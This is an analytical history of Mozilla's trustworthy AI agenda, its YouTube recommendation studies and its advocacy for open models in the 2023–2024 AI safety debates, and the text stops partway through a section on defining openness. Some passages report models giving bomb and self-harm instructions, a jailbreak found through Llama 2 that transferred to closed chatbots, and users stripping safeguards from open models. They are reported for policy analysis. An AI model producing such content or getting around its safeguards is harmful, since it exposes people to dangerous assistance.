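# Mozilla's trustworthy AI program and its case for open models in the AI safety debate

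## The 2020 trustworthy AI agenda and the work it funded (2018 to early 2024)

The Mozilla Foundation is a nonprofit whose subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, makes the Firefox web browser. Around 2019 the Foundation made "trustworthy AI" the focus of its grants, fellowships and public campaigns. From 2023 it also argued that openness makes AI safer and that governments should not restrict openly released models. Mark Surman, the Foundation's president, led both efforts.

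Mozilla began in 1998 as a community open source project, whose code anyone may read, change and redistribute. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) describes Mozilla as having two halves. The Mozilla Foundation leads "movement building" (research, campaigns, grants), and the Mozilla Corporation, which the Foundation wholly owns, does the market-based work. Most of Mozilla's income comes from search companies, above all Google, that pay to be the default search engine in Firefox. Firefox also competes with Google's browser, Chrome. So when the Foundation campaigns against a Google service such as YouTube, it is criticizing a competitor that also funds Mozilla.

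A few technical terms matter from 2023 onward. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Training produces the model's weights, a huge set of learned numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Open source AI meets a stricter standard. Anyone may use, study, modify and share the system, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, also asks for the code and detailed information about the training data. "Open model" covers both open-weight models and open source AI. Mozilla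 used little of this vocabulary in its early AI work, which dealt with recommendation algorithms, political ad targeting and smart speakers.

### From "machine decision making" to a theory of change

In November 2018 Foundation staff recommended to Mozilla's board that the organization concentrate on "better machine decision making." Mozilla publicly documented how this focus developed. In April 2019 the staff narrowed it to consumer technology, where they thought Mozilla could have the most effect. By May they had shortlisted four themes: accountability, agency, rights and open source. By August only agency and accountability remained as the main outcomes.

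A draft white paper followed in May 2020. In its *Request for comment*, the Mozilla Foundation invited reactions through September and promised a revised version by the end of the year. The final paper, "Creating Trustworthy AI," came out in December. Mozilla called it an action plan rather than traditional research, and said comments had sharpened the paper's definitions and made racial justice more prominent.

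Mozilla defined AI broadly, counting everything from simple automation to complex machine learning systems, along with the people who maintain them. It took the term "trustworthy AI" from an expert group advising the European Union and defined it as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and considers accountability, agency and well-being. Mozilla narrowed the paper's scope by leaving military weapons, government surveillance and police facial recognition mostly to other organizations, arguing that technologies often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them.

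Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* names eight challenges. Monopoly is near the top of the list, since only a handful of companies have the resources to build AI. The list also includes invasive data collection, biased or discriminatory results, and companies that do not disclose how their systems work. Mozilla responded with two principles, agency and accountability. Agency means designers build in privacy, transparency and human well-being from the start. Accountability means companies face consequences when their systems discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe. Mozilla wanted both because it assumed that good design would never prevent every harm.

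A theory of change is a plan that states which actions are expected to produce which results, and why. Mozilla's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* sets out four paths. Surman and his co-writers restated much of the reasoning behind them in the Foundation's February 2024 review of the program (Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*):

- To change industry norms, universities would teach computing students about social consequences and companies would hire more varied teams. Those people would then use trustworthy guidelines and tools in their work.
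- To get better products, developers needed building blocks such as auditing tools and privacy-preserving training methods, and startups needed investors who would back business models that protect people's privacy. Early adopters would take up what the startups made.
- To generate demand, campaigns and buyer's guides would inform consumers, who would choose trustworthy products or ask for them where none existed. Companies would respond because their revenue depends on their users.
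- To create regulation and incentives, governments would acquire the skills to understand AI, then enforce existing laws and write new ones.

Mozilla modeled this approach on its own history. In the early 2000s, regulators restricted Microsoft's use of Windows to favor Internet Explorer, open source developers built Firefox, web developers adopted common standards, and consumers switched browsers. Mozilla concluded that trustworthy AI would also require progress on several fronts at once.

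The precedent is real, but it fits AI poorly in one respect. A community project could write a competitive browser, but Surman and colleagues concede that small teams cannot afford to train a model like GPT-4, which they say takes thousands of specialized chips costing as much as $30,000 each. Relying on consumer demand has a related weakness, because consumers can only choose a better product if someone has built one. Mozilla seems to have recognized this, since it wrote that the most important thing it could do itself was to demonstrate trustworthy products "in action."

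It is hard to tell whether Mozilla met most of the numerical targets it published for 2020. It did publish a white paper in the first half of the year, as planned, if the May draft counts. It wanted 25,000 people to share stories or browsing data as evidence of how AI works, and 37,380 installed its YouTube research extension, though that count runs to May 2021. It also wanted 250 people and organizations to comment or help map the field, 25 concrete collaborations, $3 million raised for work on data stewardship (new ways of governing data), and ten awards or fellowships on the same subject. The December 2020 announcement mentions commenters ranging from Polish digital rights groups to European policymakers, and two funds in development with partner foundations, but it gives no totals for those four targets.

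### Fellows, grants and companies

In 2020, Mozilla said it spent more than $20 million a year on movement building, and it directed that budget toward trustworthy AI. Part of the money went to individuals. By May 2020, the Foundation had spent about $4 million on art projects and fellowships exploring AI's effects on society. Surman and colleagues count more than 50 fellows since 2019.

Two of them, Abeba Birhane and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, appeared on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential people in AI. Both work on algorithmic auditing, the testing of automated systems from outside. Birhane studied the enormous web datasets that developers use to train AI and found that "as datasets scale, hateful content also scales." This matters because some developers had hoped larger models would fix toxic output without further effort. Raji later wrote for *The Atlantic* about attending one of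 the US Senate's closed-door AI forums and argued that present harms are more urgent than hypothetical existential ones.

Institutional grants were modest. The Responsible Computing Challenge awarded $2.7 million to 33 institutions to teach the social context of computing. In 2023 the Foundation committed $1.3 million to technical projects, partly through the Mozilla Technology Fund. One of the fund's grantees exposes discrimination in the AI services that landlords use to screen tenants. A separate Mozilla program supported llamafile, which packs a language model into a single file that runs on an ordinary laptop.

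Mozilla put larger sums into companies. In March 2023 it invested $30 million in Mozilla.ai, a startup with Surman as board chair and the computer scientist Moez Draief as managing director. Surman and Draief (2023), in *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, said the company would help build an open source "stack" (the layers of data, models and software that make up an AI product), beginning with tools that add a "trust layer" to large language models. Mozilla Ventures, the group's venture capital fund, had invested $4 million in young companies by early 2024. Its portfolio included Themis AI, whose software helps models recognize when their output is unreliable, and Lelapa AI, a South African company working on African languages. Mozilla.ai alone received more than 20 times what the Foundation committed to technical grants in 2023, which fits the view that working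 products were what was missing.

### RegretsReporter: studying YouTube with volunteers

The best-documented work of the period is RegretsReporter, a browser extension through which YouTube viewers sent Mozilla data about their experience on the site. Mozilla had published 28 viewers' accounts of harmful recommendations in 2019. YouTube did not give researchers the data needed to check how common such experiences were, so Mozilla asked its supporters for it.

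For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report videos they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. To report a video, a volunteer clicked an icon and filled in a form. The extension then sent the video's title, its view count and how the volunteer had reached it, plus, with permission, up to five pages visited earlier. It also counted the videos each volunteer watched, so Mozilla could calculate the rate of reports. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed the extension and 1,662 of them, about 4%, filed 3,362 reports. Research assistants at the University of Exeter judged 1,141 of the reports against YouTube's own rules.

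Recommended videos made up 71% of the reports, but this headline figure means little alone because recommendations also drive 70% of viewing time, according to a YouTube executive cited by Mozilla. The rates are more informative. Volunteers regretted 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching, a gap of about 45% (Mozilla reported it as 40%). Hackett (2021) pointed out in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds* that people are less likely to regret something they went looking for, so even this gap is weak evidence against the algorithm.

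Where Mozilla had a record of what the volunteer had been watching, 43.3% of the regretted recommendations were unrelated to it. Regret rates were 60% higher in countries where English is not the main language. By June 2021, 189 of the reported videos were no longer on YouTube, some because they broke its rules. They had collected 160 million views in total before they disappeared. But the Exeter assistants thought only an estimated 12.2% of reported videos should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended.

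YouTube replied that it had made over 30 changes in the past year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules, now made up well under 1% of what people watched through recommendations. TNW (2021) printed a fuller statement, in which the company said it recommends more than 200 million videos a day on its homepage alone. Both sides' numbers can be right, since 13.9 in 10,000 is about 0.14%. Outsiders could not check YouTube's figure because the company had not disclosed how it defines borderline content.

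In 2022 Ricks and McCrosky ran a randomized experiment, a much stronger design. They wanted to know whether YouTube's buttons for refusing recommendations work. A new version of the extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on videos and assigned volunteers at random to six groups. In four groups, pressing it sent YouTube a real signal: "Dislike," "Not interested," "Don't recommend channel" or removal from the watch history. In the control group it sent nothing, which showed what YouTube would have recommended anyway. The remaining group saw no button, so that Mozilla could test whether an easier control leads people to give more feedback. (It roughly doubled the rate, once the analysts set aside the heaviest users.)

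According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 people took part and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. The researchers paired each rejected video with the recommendations that followed it, and called a pair "bad" if the two videos were too similar. Assistants judged 44,434 of the roughly 163 million pairs by hand, and a machine learning model estimated the rest.

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that about 2.3% of all video pairs in the control group were bad. The percentages in the press were much higher because they came from the hand-judged pairs, a sample that Mozilla had weighted toward likely matches. In that sample, the control group's rate was 39%. "Don't recommend channel" lowered it to 22%, while "Dislike" and "Not interested" lowered it only to 35%. Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022) wrongly presents the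 39% as a share of participants rather than of video pairs.

Mozilla concluded that even the best button prevented fewer than half of unwanted recommendations. YouTube objected to how Mozilla measured this. The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations* quotes YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez, who said that viewers can block particular videos or channels, and that the controls leave whole topics alone to avoid creating echo chambers. The criticism is fair, and Mozilla had partly conceded it by writing that one press of a button perhaps should not suppress a topic for good. The channel button is better judged by whether the same channel comes back. It cut the share of later recommendations from the rejected video's channel to 0.1%, compared with 0.4% in the control group, so it worked most of the time but not reliably.

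*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), an independent study, used automated accounts posing as viewers. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, then applied one tactic 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla's *Does this button work?*) | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
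|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the least effective button in Mozilla's experiment but the most effective tactic in the one by Liu and colleagues at Michigan. Differences in how the button was used probably explain much of this. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any recommendations did so about five times each on average, over months in which they went on watching whatever they liked. Michigan's automated accounts pressed the button on every homepage where the topic appeared and watched nothing else. The Michigan test was also small, with five accounts for each combination of topic and tactic. If both results hold, the button works for persistent users but does little for occasional ones. About 44% of the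 US adults in the Michigan survey did not know it existed. Both teams found the recommendations beside a playing video harder to change than those on the homepage, and in the Michigan test no tactic changed them significantly.

Self-selection affects the two Mozilla studies differently. People who install an extension called RegretsReporter are probably unusually unhappy with YouTube, and only a small minority of them filed reports. The 2021 data can therefore prove that certain recommendations happened and suggest patterns, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a typical viewer sees a video they regret. Mozilla acknowledged that even the gap between countries could reflect different reporting habits. In the 2022 study, random assignment made the groups comparable, so the differences between buttons are good evidence of how the buttons worked for these volunteers. It is not known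 whether the same percentages hold for YouTube's whole audience.

Mozilla's *bringing research to life* reports that the 2022 study drew 125 press stories and more than 10,000 petition signatures, and led to conversations with YouTube and EU lawmakers. Surman and colleagues credit a multi-year Mozilla campaign for YouTube's announcement in September 2023 that it would give civil society researchers access to data. Mozilla's influence on that decision is hard to isolate because the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to open data to researchers, had just begun to apply to YouTube.

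### The February 2024 review

Surman and colleagues reviewed the four paths again in early 2024, after ChatGPT had made AI a mainstream subject. They found the most progress in public awareness and policy. Hollywood's writers and actors had won limits on studios' use of AI, the White House had issued an executive order on AI safety, and EU lawmakers had agreed in principle on the AI Act. Mozilla says its lobbying helped secure the act's binding rules for foundation models. Open models such as Llama, Falcon and Mixtral had begun to offer an alternative to closed ones. Others were responsible for much of this progress, and the review seldom distinguishes Mozilla's contribution from theirs.

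The problem of market power had worsened. Leading developers had stopped publishing their research and started selling access to their models, and large technology companies had bought influence over the newer laboratories by investing in them. Some companies were cutting the diversity programs that the norms path relied on. Consumers still had few mainstream products that gave them a real choice about AI, which Surman and colleagues called "a key gap in the market." Mozilla had hoped to help fill that gap with its own products.

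The biggest change was the greater importance Mozilla gave to openness. In 2020 none of the four outcomes mentioned open source, which appeared mainly as part of Mozilla's history and as one way to be transparent. By 2024 Surman and colleagues had "come to believe" that open source and broad market access were key to both agency and accountability, and they made openness the guiding principle for Mozilla's next steps. The review reprints the open letter on AI safety and openness that Mozilla published the previous October. When Mozilla announced the review, it urged the wider movement to push back on regulations that would make AI "even less open."

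Mozilla's own research supports only part of this. RegretsReporter makes a good case that outsiders need access to the systems they are trying to check. But in 2021 Mozilla asked YouTube for controlled access, which would let researchers run tests and inspect code and training data under vetted conditions on data protection and security. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is a different remedy with different risks, and the YouTube studies don't test it.

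The review acknowledges some of those risks. When Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023, researchers quickly found that it would give instructions for making bombs and for self-harm, and Mistral's founder replied that safety was the job of whoever builds applications on the model. Surman and colleagues concluded that openness alone does not make a model trustworthy. They also admitted that the open source community had not agreed on what "open" means for AI or on which guardrails a release should have, and planned a series of workshops with Columbia University on these questions.

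## The 2023 Joint Statement and the first dispute over restricting open models (2023 to 2024)

Mozilla first made its case for openness a few months before the 2024 review, while governments were arguing over how to control the most capable AI models. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Two days later, the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which focused on catastrophic risks. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reports that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other leading researchers had met in England in October and called for policies to prevent "unacceptable risks from advanced AI."

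Some proposals would have limited who could release a model. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to the Senate that the government license developers of powerful models. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes advice from the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits, against openly releasing the most capable models, and a law proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that could make developers liable for harm their models cause.

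Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared at the end of October. It was signed by 1,821 people, starting with Camille François of Columbia University and Mark Surman. Some signatories worked for companies that release open models, including Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models. Others were critics of the industry, such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. Government ministers from France and Taiwan also signed.

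The signatories are less independent than they look. At least a dozen of the 82 that Mozilla displays are its own staff, its fellows or founders of companies it backed, and Meta and Mistral had a commercial reason to oppose limits on releasing weights. Kak and Buolamwini had no such stake, so their support counts for more.

The signers conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They also said they held different views on how open source AI should be "managed and released," so the statement contains no rule for deciding which models to publish. Someone who wanted every model released and someone who wanted the most dangerous ones held back could both sign it in good faith.

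### Testing the argument

The 2023 Joint Statement argues that openness serves safety. It says that people misuse closed models too, that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that governments concentrate power in a few companies when they rush into the wrong regulation.

People do misuse closed models, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the safeguards on them cannot withstand determined attacks. But this shows only that keeping a model closed does not guarantee safety. To show that openness does not make models less safe, Mozilla would need evidence that open and closed models lead to similar amounts of harm. Within about a week it was asserting this without giving evidence. In a post about a Senate forum, Mozilla called proprietary technologies "equally susceptible to abuse," and its *A Third Way on AI* (2023), by Surman and a co-writer, called them "just as likely to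 be abused." The claim does not hold for at least one kind of harm. Open image generators have made it much easier to create sexual images of real people without their consent, and Bommasani and colleagues found that the safeguards on closed models work relatively well against this.

The claim about scrutiny has better support, though a leading example can also be used against it. In 2023 researchers used open models, including Meta's Llama 2, to find a way past safety filters, and the same method worked on closed chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, told senators that this showed how open models help people audit closed ones. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, cited the same research as evidence of a danger, because releasing one model had exposed weaknesses in others. Which reading is right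 depends on whether developers can fix such a weakness before attackers exploit it, and neither Surman nor Seger's group offered evidence on that.

Weights also reveal only part of how a developer made a model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that tracing a bias to its source requires the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out. Still, companies that release weights tend to disclose more than closed developers, and scored about 20 percentage points higher on a 2023 transparency index.

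The worry about regulation is well founded, because a law can hurt open developers even when legislators don't intend it. Liability for everything people do with a model would fall hardest on open developers, who can't control that use. Rules requiring watermarks in AI-generated content are also harder for them to meet, because users can modify an open model so that it no longer adds them. But concentrated power and misuse are different harms, and a rule could entrench large companies and still prevent an attack. The worry is therefore a reason to write rules carefully, but it isn't evidence that openness is safe. Openness may also reduce concentration less than the signers hoped. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated.

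The four steps support only the modest conclusion that tight proprietary control is not the only path to safety. The signers were right to call the opposite view "naive at best," but few of their opponents held it, and Seger's group itself wanted outside researchers to have access to closed models. The statement's last line, that openness is "an antidote, not a poison," is a much stronger claim than the steps can support.

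### The case for holding some models back

Seger and colleagues, led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published their paper in September 2023, before the Joint Statement. They accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they worried that the highly capable models they expected soon might help non-experts make biological weapons or help criminals attack critical infrastructure.

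They give four main reasons for caution. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model, whereas a company running a closed model can watch for abuse and block accounts. Users can modify the model in ways that may remove its safeguards. Finally, nobody has to adopt a corrected version, and people who want the dangerous ability have a strong reason to keep the old one.

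Cost would not be much of a barrier either. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million on computing to train its largest Llama 2 model, but that a user could run a 750-word prompt for at most six cents.

Mozilla's reply rests largely on the history of open source software, where decades of public scrutiny have produced reliable products such as Linux and Firefox. The comparison works for some of the objections but not for others:

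| | Open source software | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a release | Impossible once people have copies | Impossible once people have copies |
| Monitoring use | The developer usually can't | The developer usually can't |
| Finding faults | Outsiders can read the code | Outsiders can test and study the model, but often cannot tell why it misbehaves |
| Repairing faults | A patch usually removes the fault | A repair is often partial |
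| Spreading the repair | Updating helps the user, though many people never do it | A safety update often removes an ability, so some users prefer the old version |

The permanence of a release is therefore not new, and the open source community relies on it. According to GitHub, the Mozilla Corporation later joined other companies in objecting to a California proposal on revoking licenses, because the proposal conflicts with open source licenses, which are perpetual and irrevocable. Permanence becomes a serious problem only when a release can do great harm and nobody can repair it afterward.

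The comparison with software fails because flaws in AI models are harder to repair. Seger's group draws on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked when publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. With software, publication usually favors defenders, because attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, and a patch is quick to write and can spread through automatic updates. With a capable AI model, publication may give attackers something they could not have obtained otherwise, while defenders wait for an incomplete fix. Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative, since the balance will differ from model to model. Surman's example in *A Third Way on AI* does not really answer them, because the critical bugs that the open source community had caught were in AI development tools, which are ordinary software and not model weights.

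As alternatives, they proposed releasing models in stages, giving vetted researchers deeper access, and paying members of the public who find safety problems. This is close to the controlled access that Mozilla asked YouTube for in 2021. They admit that this approach also has weaknesses. Companies can choose friendly auditors, and restricted weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did within about a week. OpenAI's trial bounty program for ChatGPT received more than 1,500 submissions but revealed few problems that the company's own testers had missed.

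The paper's main limitation is that it is a forecast. Seger and colleagues thought existing models had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. They relied partly on a warning from Anthropic, which expected models to substantially help with biological misuse within two or three years.

### Marginal risk

In December 2023, Bommasani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford and Princeton, made what became the main reply, arguing that policymakers should look at marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models and other existing tools. For example, releasing a model adds little danger if it repeats information about a virus that anyone can read on Wikipedia.

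They found little evidence of added harm for most kinds of misuse. Reaching an audience is harder for a disinformation campaign than writing the text. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory and practical skill as well as instructions. Email filters and operating systems stop many phishing attacks, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Voice-cloning scams were harder to judge, because closed services can deter criminals by asking for a credit card and tracing recordings to an account. The clear exceptions were sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material, where open models had already caused documented harm. But the licensing proposals of 2023 would not have covered these cases, because they targeted models that take enormous computing power to train, and image generators take far less.

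Kapoor, Bommasani and a larger group turned the idea into a six-part test in February 2024. A researcher should name the threat, measure the existing risk, describe current defenses, show how much risk the open model adds, judge how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. They applied the test to seven earlier studies, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They said those studies could not by themselves show added risk, but did not call them wrong.

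Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because defenders can use the same tools and usually have better access to the systems. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because users could adapt an open model to depict a specific person, run it on an ordinary laptop and avoid the limits on closed services.

Meeting this standard requires comparative experiments. To study biological risk, for instance, researchers would have to compare people who use an open model with similar people who have only a search engine or a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early 2024 studies that compared language models to internet access. Neither found that the models significantly improved access to the information an attacker needs. Those results apply to the models of the time, and better models would require new tests.

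The researchers acknowledge that the test does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. At least nine of the 25 researchers had signed the Joint Statement, so the group was not neutral.

The two camps disagreed more about who should bear the burden of proof than about the facts. Both accepted that there was little evidence of extreme harm from existing models. Bommasani's group saw this as a reason not to restrict open models. Seger's group argued that because a release cannot be undone, good evidence might come too late to act on. Marginal risk is a sound way to measure harm, but it does not determine how much proof to require before an irreversible decision.

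### From the open letter to Washington

On November 7, 2023, a week after the Joint Statement, Surman and his co-writer set out a policy program in *A Third Way on AI*. They named three "levers": well-designed regulation, open markets and open source. They liked the executive order's attention to present harms and competition, and welcomed the EU's discussion of open source in its AI Act. They were unhappy with the summit's emphasis on self-regulation by AI companies and with talk of licensing large language models. They admitted that companies can misuse open source to consolidate their own power.

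Surman gave the Senate a more detailed version the next day. He asked for a federal privacy law and for binding rules that would also cover small companies and open source developers. He opposed restrictive licensing, which he said would turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers." He wanted everyone who builds and deploys a system to share liability in proportion to what each can do to prevent harm. In his view, a small nonprofit that publishes a model should not face the same obligations as a large technology company that releases one as part of its business strategy. He warned senators that some companies use openness as a facade.

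Surman's position was more careful than the slogan about an antidote. He accepted that every project should meet minimum criteria for responsible release, but distinguished this from effectively banning open source because of hypothetical harms. He did not say what the criteria should be or what a developer should do with a model that fails them, the questions on which Seger's group had concentrated.

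The executive order told the Commerce Department to report on powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments in February 2024, which let both sides continue the argument. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, organized a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). It was signed by 24 academics and 23 organizations, ranging from the National Fair Housing Alliance to the free-market R Street Institute.

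The letter is better argued than the Joint Statement. Its signers say they "do not claim that openness is always beneficial" and that it can make some risks worse. They ask the government to base policy on evidence of marginal risk and to look for better warning signs than the amount of computing power used in training. They oppose broad export controls on weights as impractical and possibly unconstitutional, since US courts have treated software code as protected speech. They think enforcing laws against particular harms would work better.

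Mozilla (2024) was more combative when it announced the letter, accusing companies with closed models of using fears about misuse to hide "a clear agenda to stifle competition." Such companies do profit from limits on their open rivals, but Mozilla offered no proof of what motivated them, and a bad motive would not make their safety concerns false. Mozilla also summarized the letter as a call for policy to focus more on AI applications than on models. Four months earlier, Surman had told the Senate to be skeptical of claims that governments should regulate only applications, because some flaws come from the original model. The two positions are compatible if Mozilla wanted duties for model developers but no limits on publishing weights, though it did not state this explicitly.

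Mozilla submitted its own comment to the NTIA on March 27. It drew on the first workshop with Columbia to describe degrees of openness, and argued that openness helps competition, science and outside oversight. It also warned that "rash decisions" could do "irreparable damage" to open source AI. This is also an argument about irreversible harm, but from regulation rather than from releasing models. It has some force, since a developer community that breaks up may not come back, but a government can reverse a bad law, unlike the release of model weights.

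NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) came out in July, after the agency had received 332 comments. NTIA concluded that current evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to leave open models unrestricted for now, collect and evaluate evidence about their risks, and prepare to act if those risks grew, possibly by limiting access to models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists possible limits, including bans on distributing weights, export controls and licensing.

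The NTIA adopted marginal risk as its standard and made it stricter. A risk would count only if it exceeded the risks posed by closed models, by other technologies, and by open models already released. The last comparison makes sense for a government deciding whether to block a new release, because blocking it achieves little if equally dangerous models are already in circulation. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could add up to a large danger even if no single one added much. The agency cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

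The agency mostly agreed on the facts with those who doubted the danger. It found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. But it accepted a central point from the other side, that developers might release dangerous models before there was enough evidence to justify restrictions. It hoped that studying leading closed models would give some warning, since open ones tend to match them within months or years. The agency left out of its study models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), such as Mistral 7B, whose release had troubled Mozilla's own reviewers.

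Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* welcomed the agency's decision not to recommend immediate restrictions and its focus on marginal risk. But the NTIA had called for patience and preparation, and had not endorsed the view that openness makes AI safer overall.

### California's SB 1047

By then Mozilla was also fighting SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In an August 8 letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported responsible development but wanted changes to keep the bill from harming the open source community. Later that month, after the bill had passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider the "serious harm" it might do and to pursue alternatives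 that address "concrete AI risks."

Legislators cited the Joint Statement in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, published by House Science Committee Democrats, arguing that SB 1047 could cement the dominance of large AI companies. They acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models but objected that the bill concentrated on "speculative misuse." The dispute was again about proof, because opponents wanted evidence that a disaster was likely before accepting the precautions that supporters sought. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

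Mozilla made the same case to federal agencies that autumn. According to a summary of its October comments, it told the Commerce Department that a proposed reporting rule for developers of powerful models did not adequately consider open source. In September, commenting on federal guidance about misuse, Mozilla (2024) wrote that open models rivaled closed ones in many cases. This was good for competition, but it weakened the NTIA's plan to use closed models as an early warning, because the government would have less time to respond if open models caught up quickly.

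## The Columbia Convenings on what openness means and how to make open systems safe (2024 to 2026)

The Joint Statement did not settle what "open" means for an AI model, or which safeguards should come with an open release. Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics took up both questions at two workshops, the Columbia Convenings. The resulting papers offer definitions, arguments and surveys of existing tools. They draw on expert deliberation rather than experiments, so they cannot by themselves show that open systems are safe.

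The first convening took place on February 29, 2024. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) names 44 participants, 11 of whom worked for Mozilla or its ventures or held one of its fellowships. Meta, IBM and Hugging Face sent people. Nobody on the list came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers had led the argument for holding some models back. The participants still disagreed. Some favored releasing models in stages, while others wanted every part of an AI system to be as open as possible.

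They had to deal with a definition written for software. A model has no single equivalent of a program's source code, because its behavior comes from training data as well as code. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) reports two views of what counts as the source. Some developers compare training to compiling, the step that turns source code into a working program, which would make the training data part of the source. Others answer that people can adapt a model without seeing the original data. The choice matters in practice because, if some of the data turns out to be fraudulent or someone withdraws consent for its use, there is no simple way to remove its influence from the weights without retraining the model.

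### The framework, piece by piece

Basdevant and colleagues describe an AI product as a stack with the model in the middle. The model has three kinds of components:

- **Datasets** include the huge collection of text or images used in the main round of training, smaller sets for teaching specific tasks, records of which answers people prefer, and test data.
- **Code** covers preparing the data, training the model, adapting it, testing it and running it.
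- **Weights** include the finished model, snapshots saved during training (called checkpoints), versions adapted to particular tasks, and compressed versions for smaller machines.

The infrastructure beneath the model consists of chips, storage, drivers and software libraries. The product people use sits above the model and includes the interface, usage logs and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Documentation, safeguards and licensing apply at every level. For example, a dataset and a set of weights may carry different licenses, and a developer may document one thoroughly and the other hardly at all.

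The group changed how it classified safeguards during its work. In March, *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024) listed guardrails as part of the model, alongside code, data and weights. By May, Basdevant and colleagues had made safeguards an attribute of the whole stack, because they considered safety measures to belong more to the system than to the model. Much of Mozilla's later argument depends on this change.

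The framework is a vocabulary and, by design, does not prescribe which parts a developer must release. It also leans toward openness. Basdevant and colleagues list 15 possible benefits, from reproducible research to cheaper public procurement, but have no matching list of harms. Tiwari (2024), in *Policy Readout*, partly addresses this with a table of drawbacks for each component. Datasets may expose personal information, and detailed knowledge of guardrails may help people get around them. For weights, the table mentions malicious alteration and "unauthorised use" but omits that developers cannot take weights back once released.

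Tiwari's recommendations are more demanding than Mozilla's public slogans. They include independent audits, a legal framework that divides liability among the people who build and deploy a system, and legally required risk assessments before certain AI applications come into wide use. The assessments would apply to uses of AI, not to publishing a model.

### A gradient, a score or a yes-or-no test

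The participants found three ways of defining openness in earlier work. The first is a gradient, on which a system is more or less open. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face had proposed one with six levels: fully closed, staged access, hosted access, paid-service access, downloadable and fully open. The second is a scoring system, which adds up scores on separate criteria. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands used 13 criteria and marked each one as open, partly open or closed. The third is a yes-or-no test of whether a system meets set requirements.

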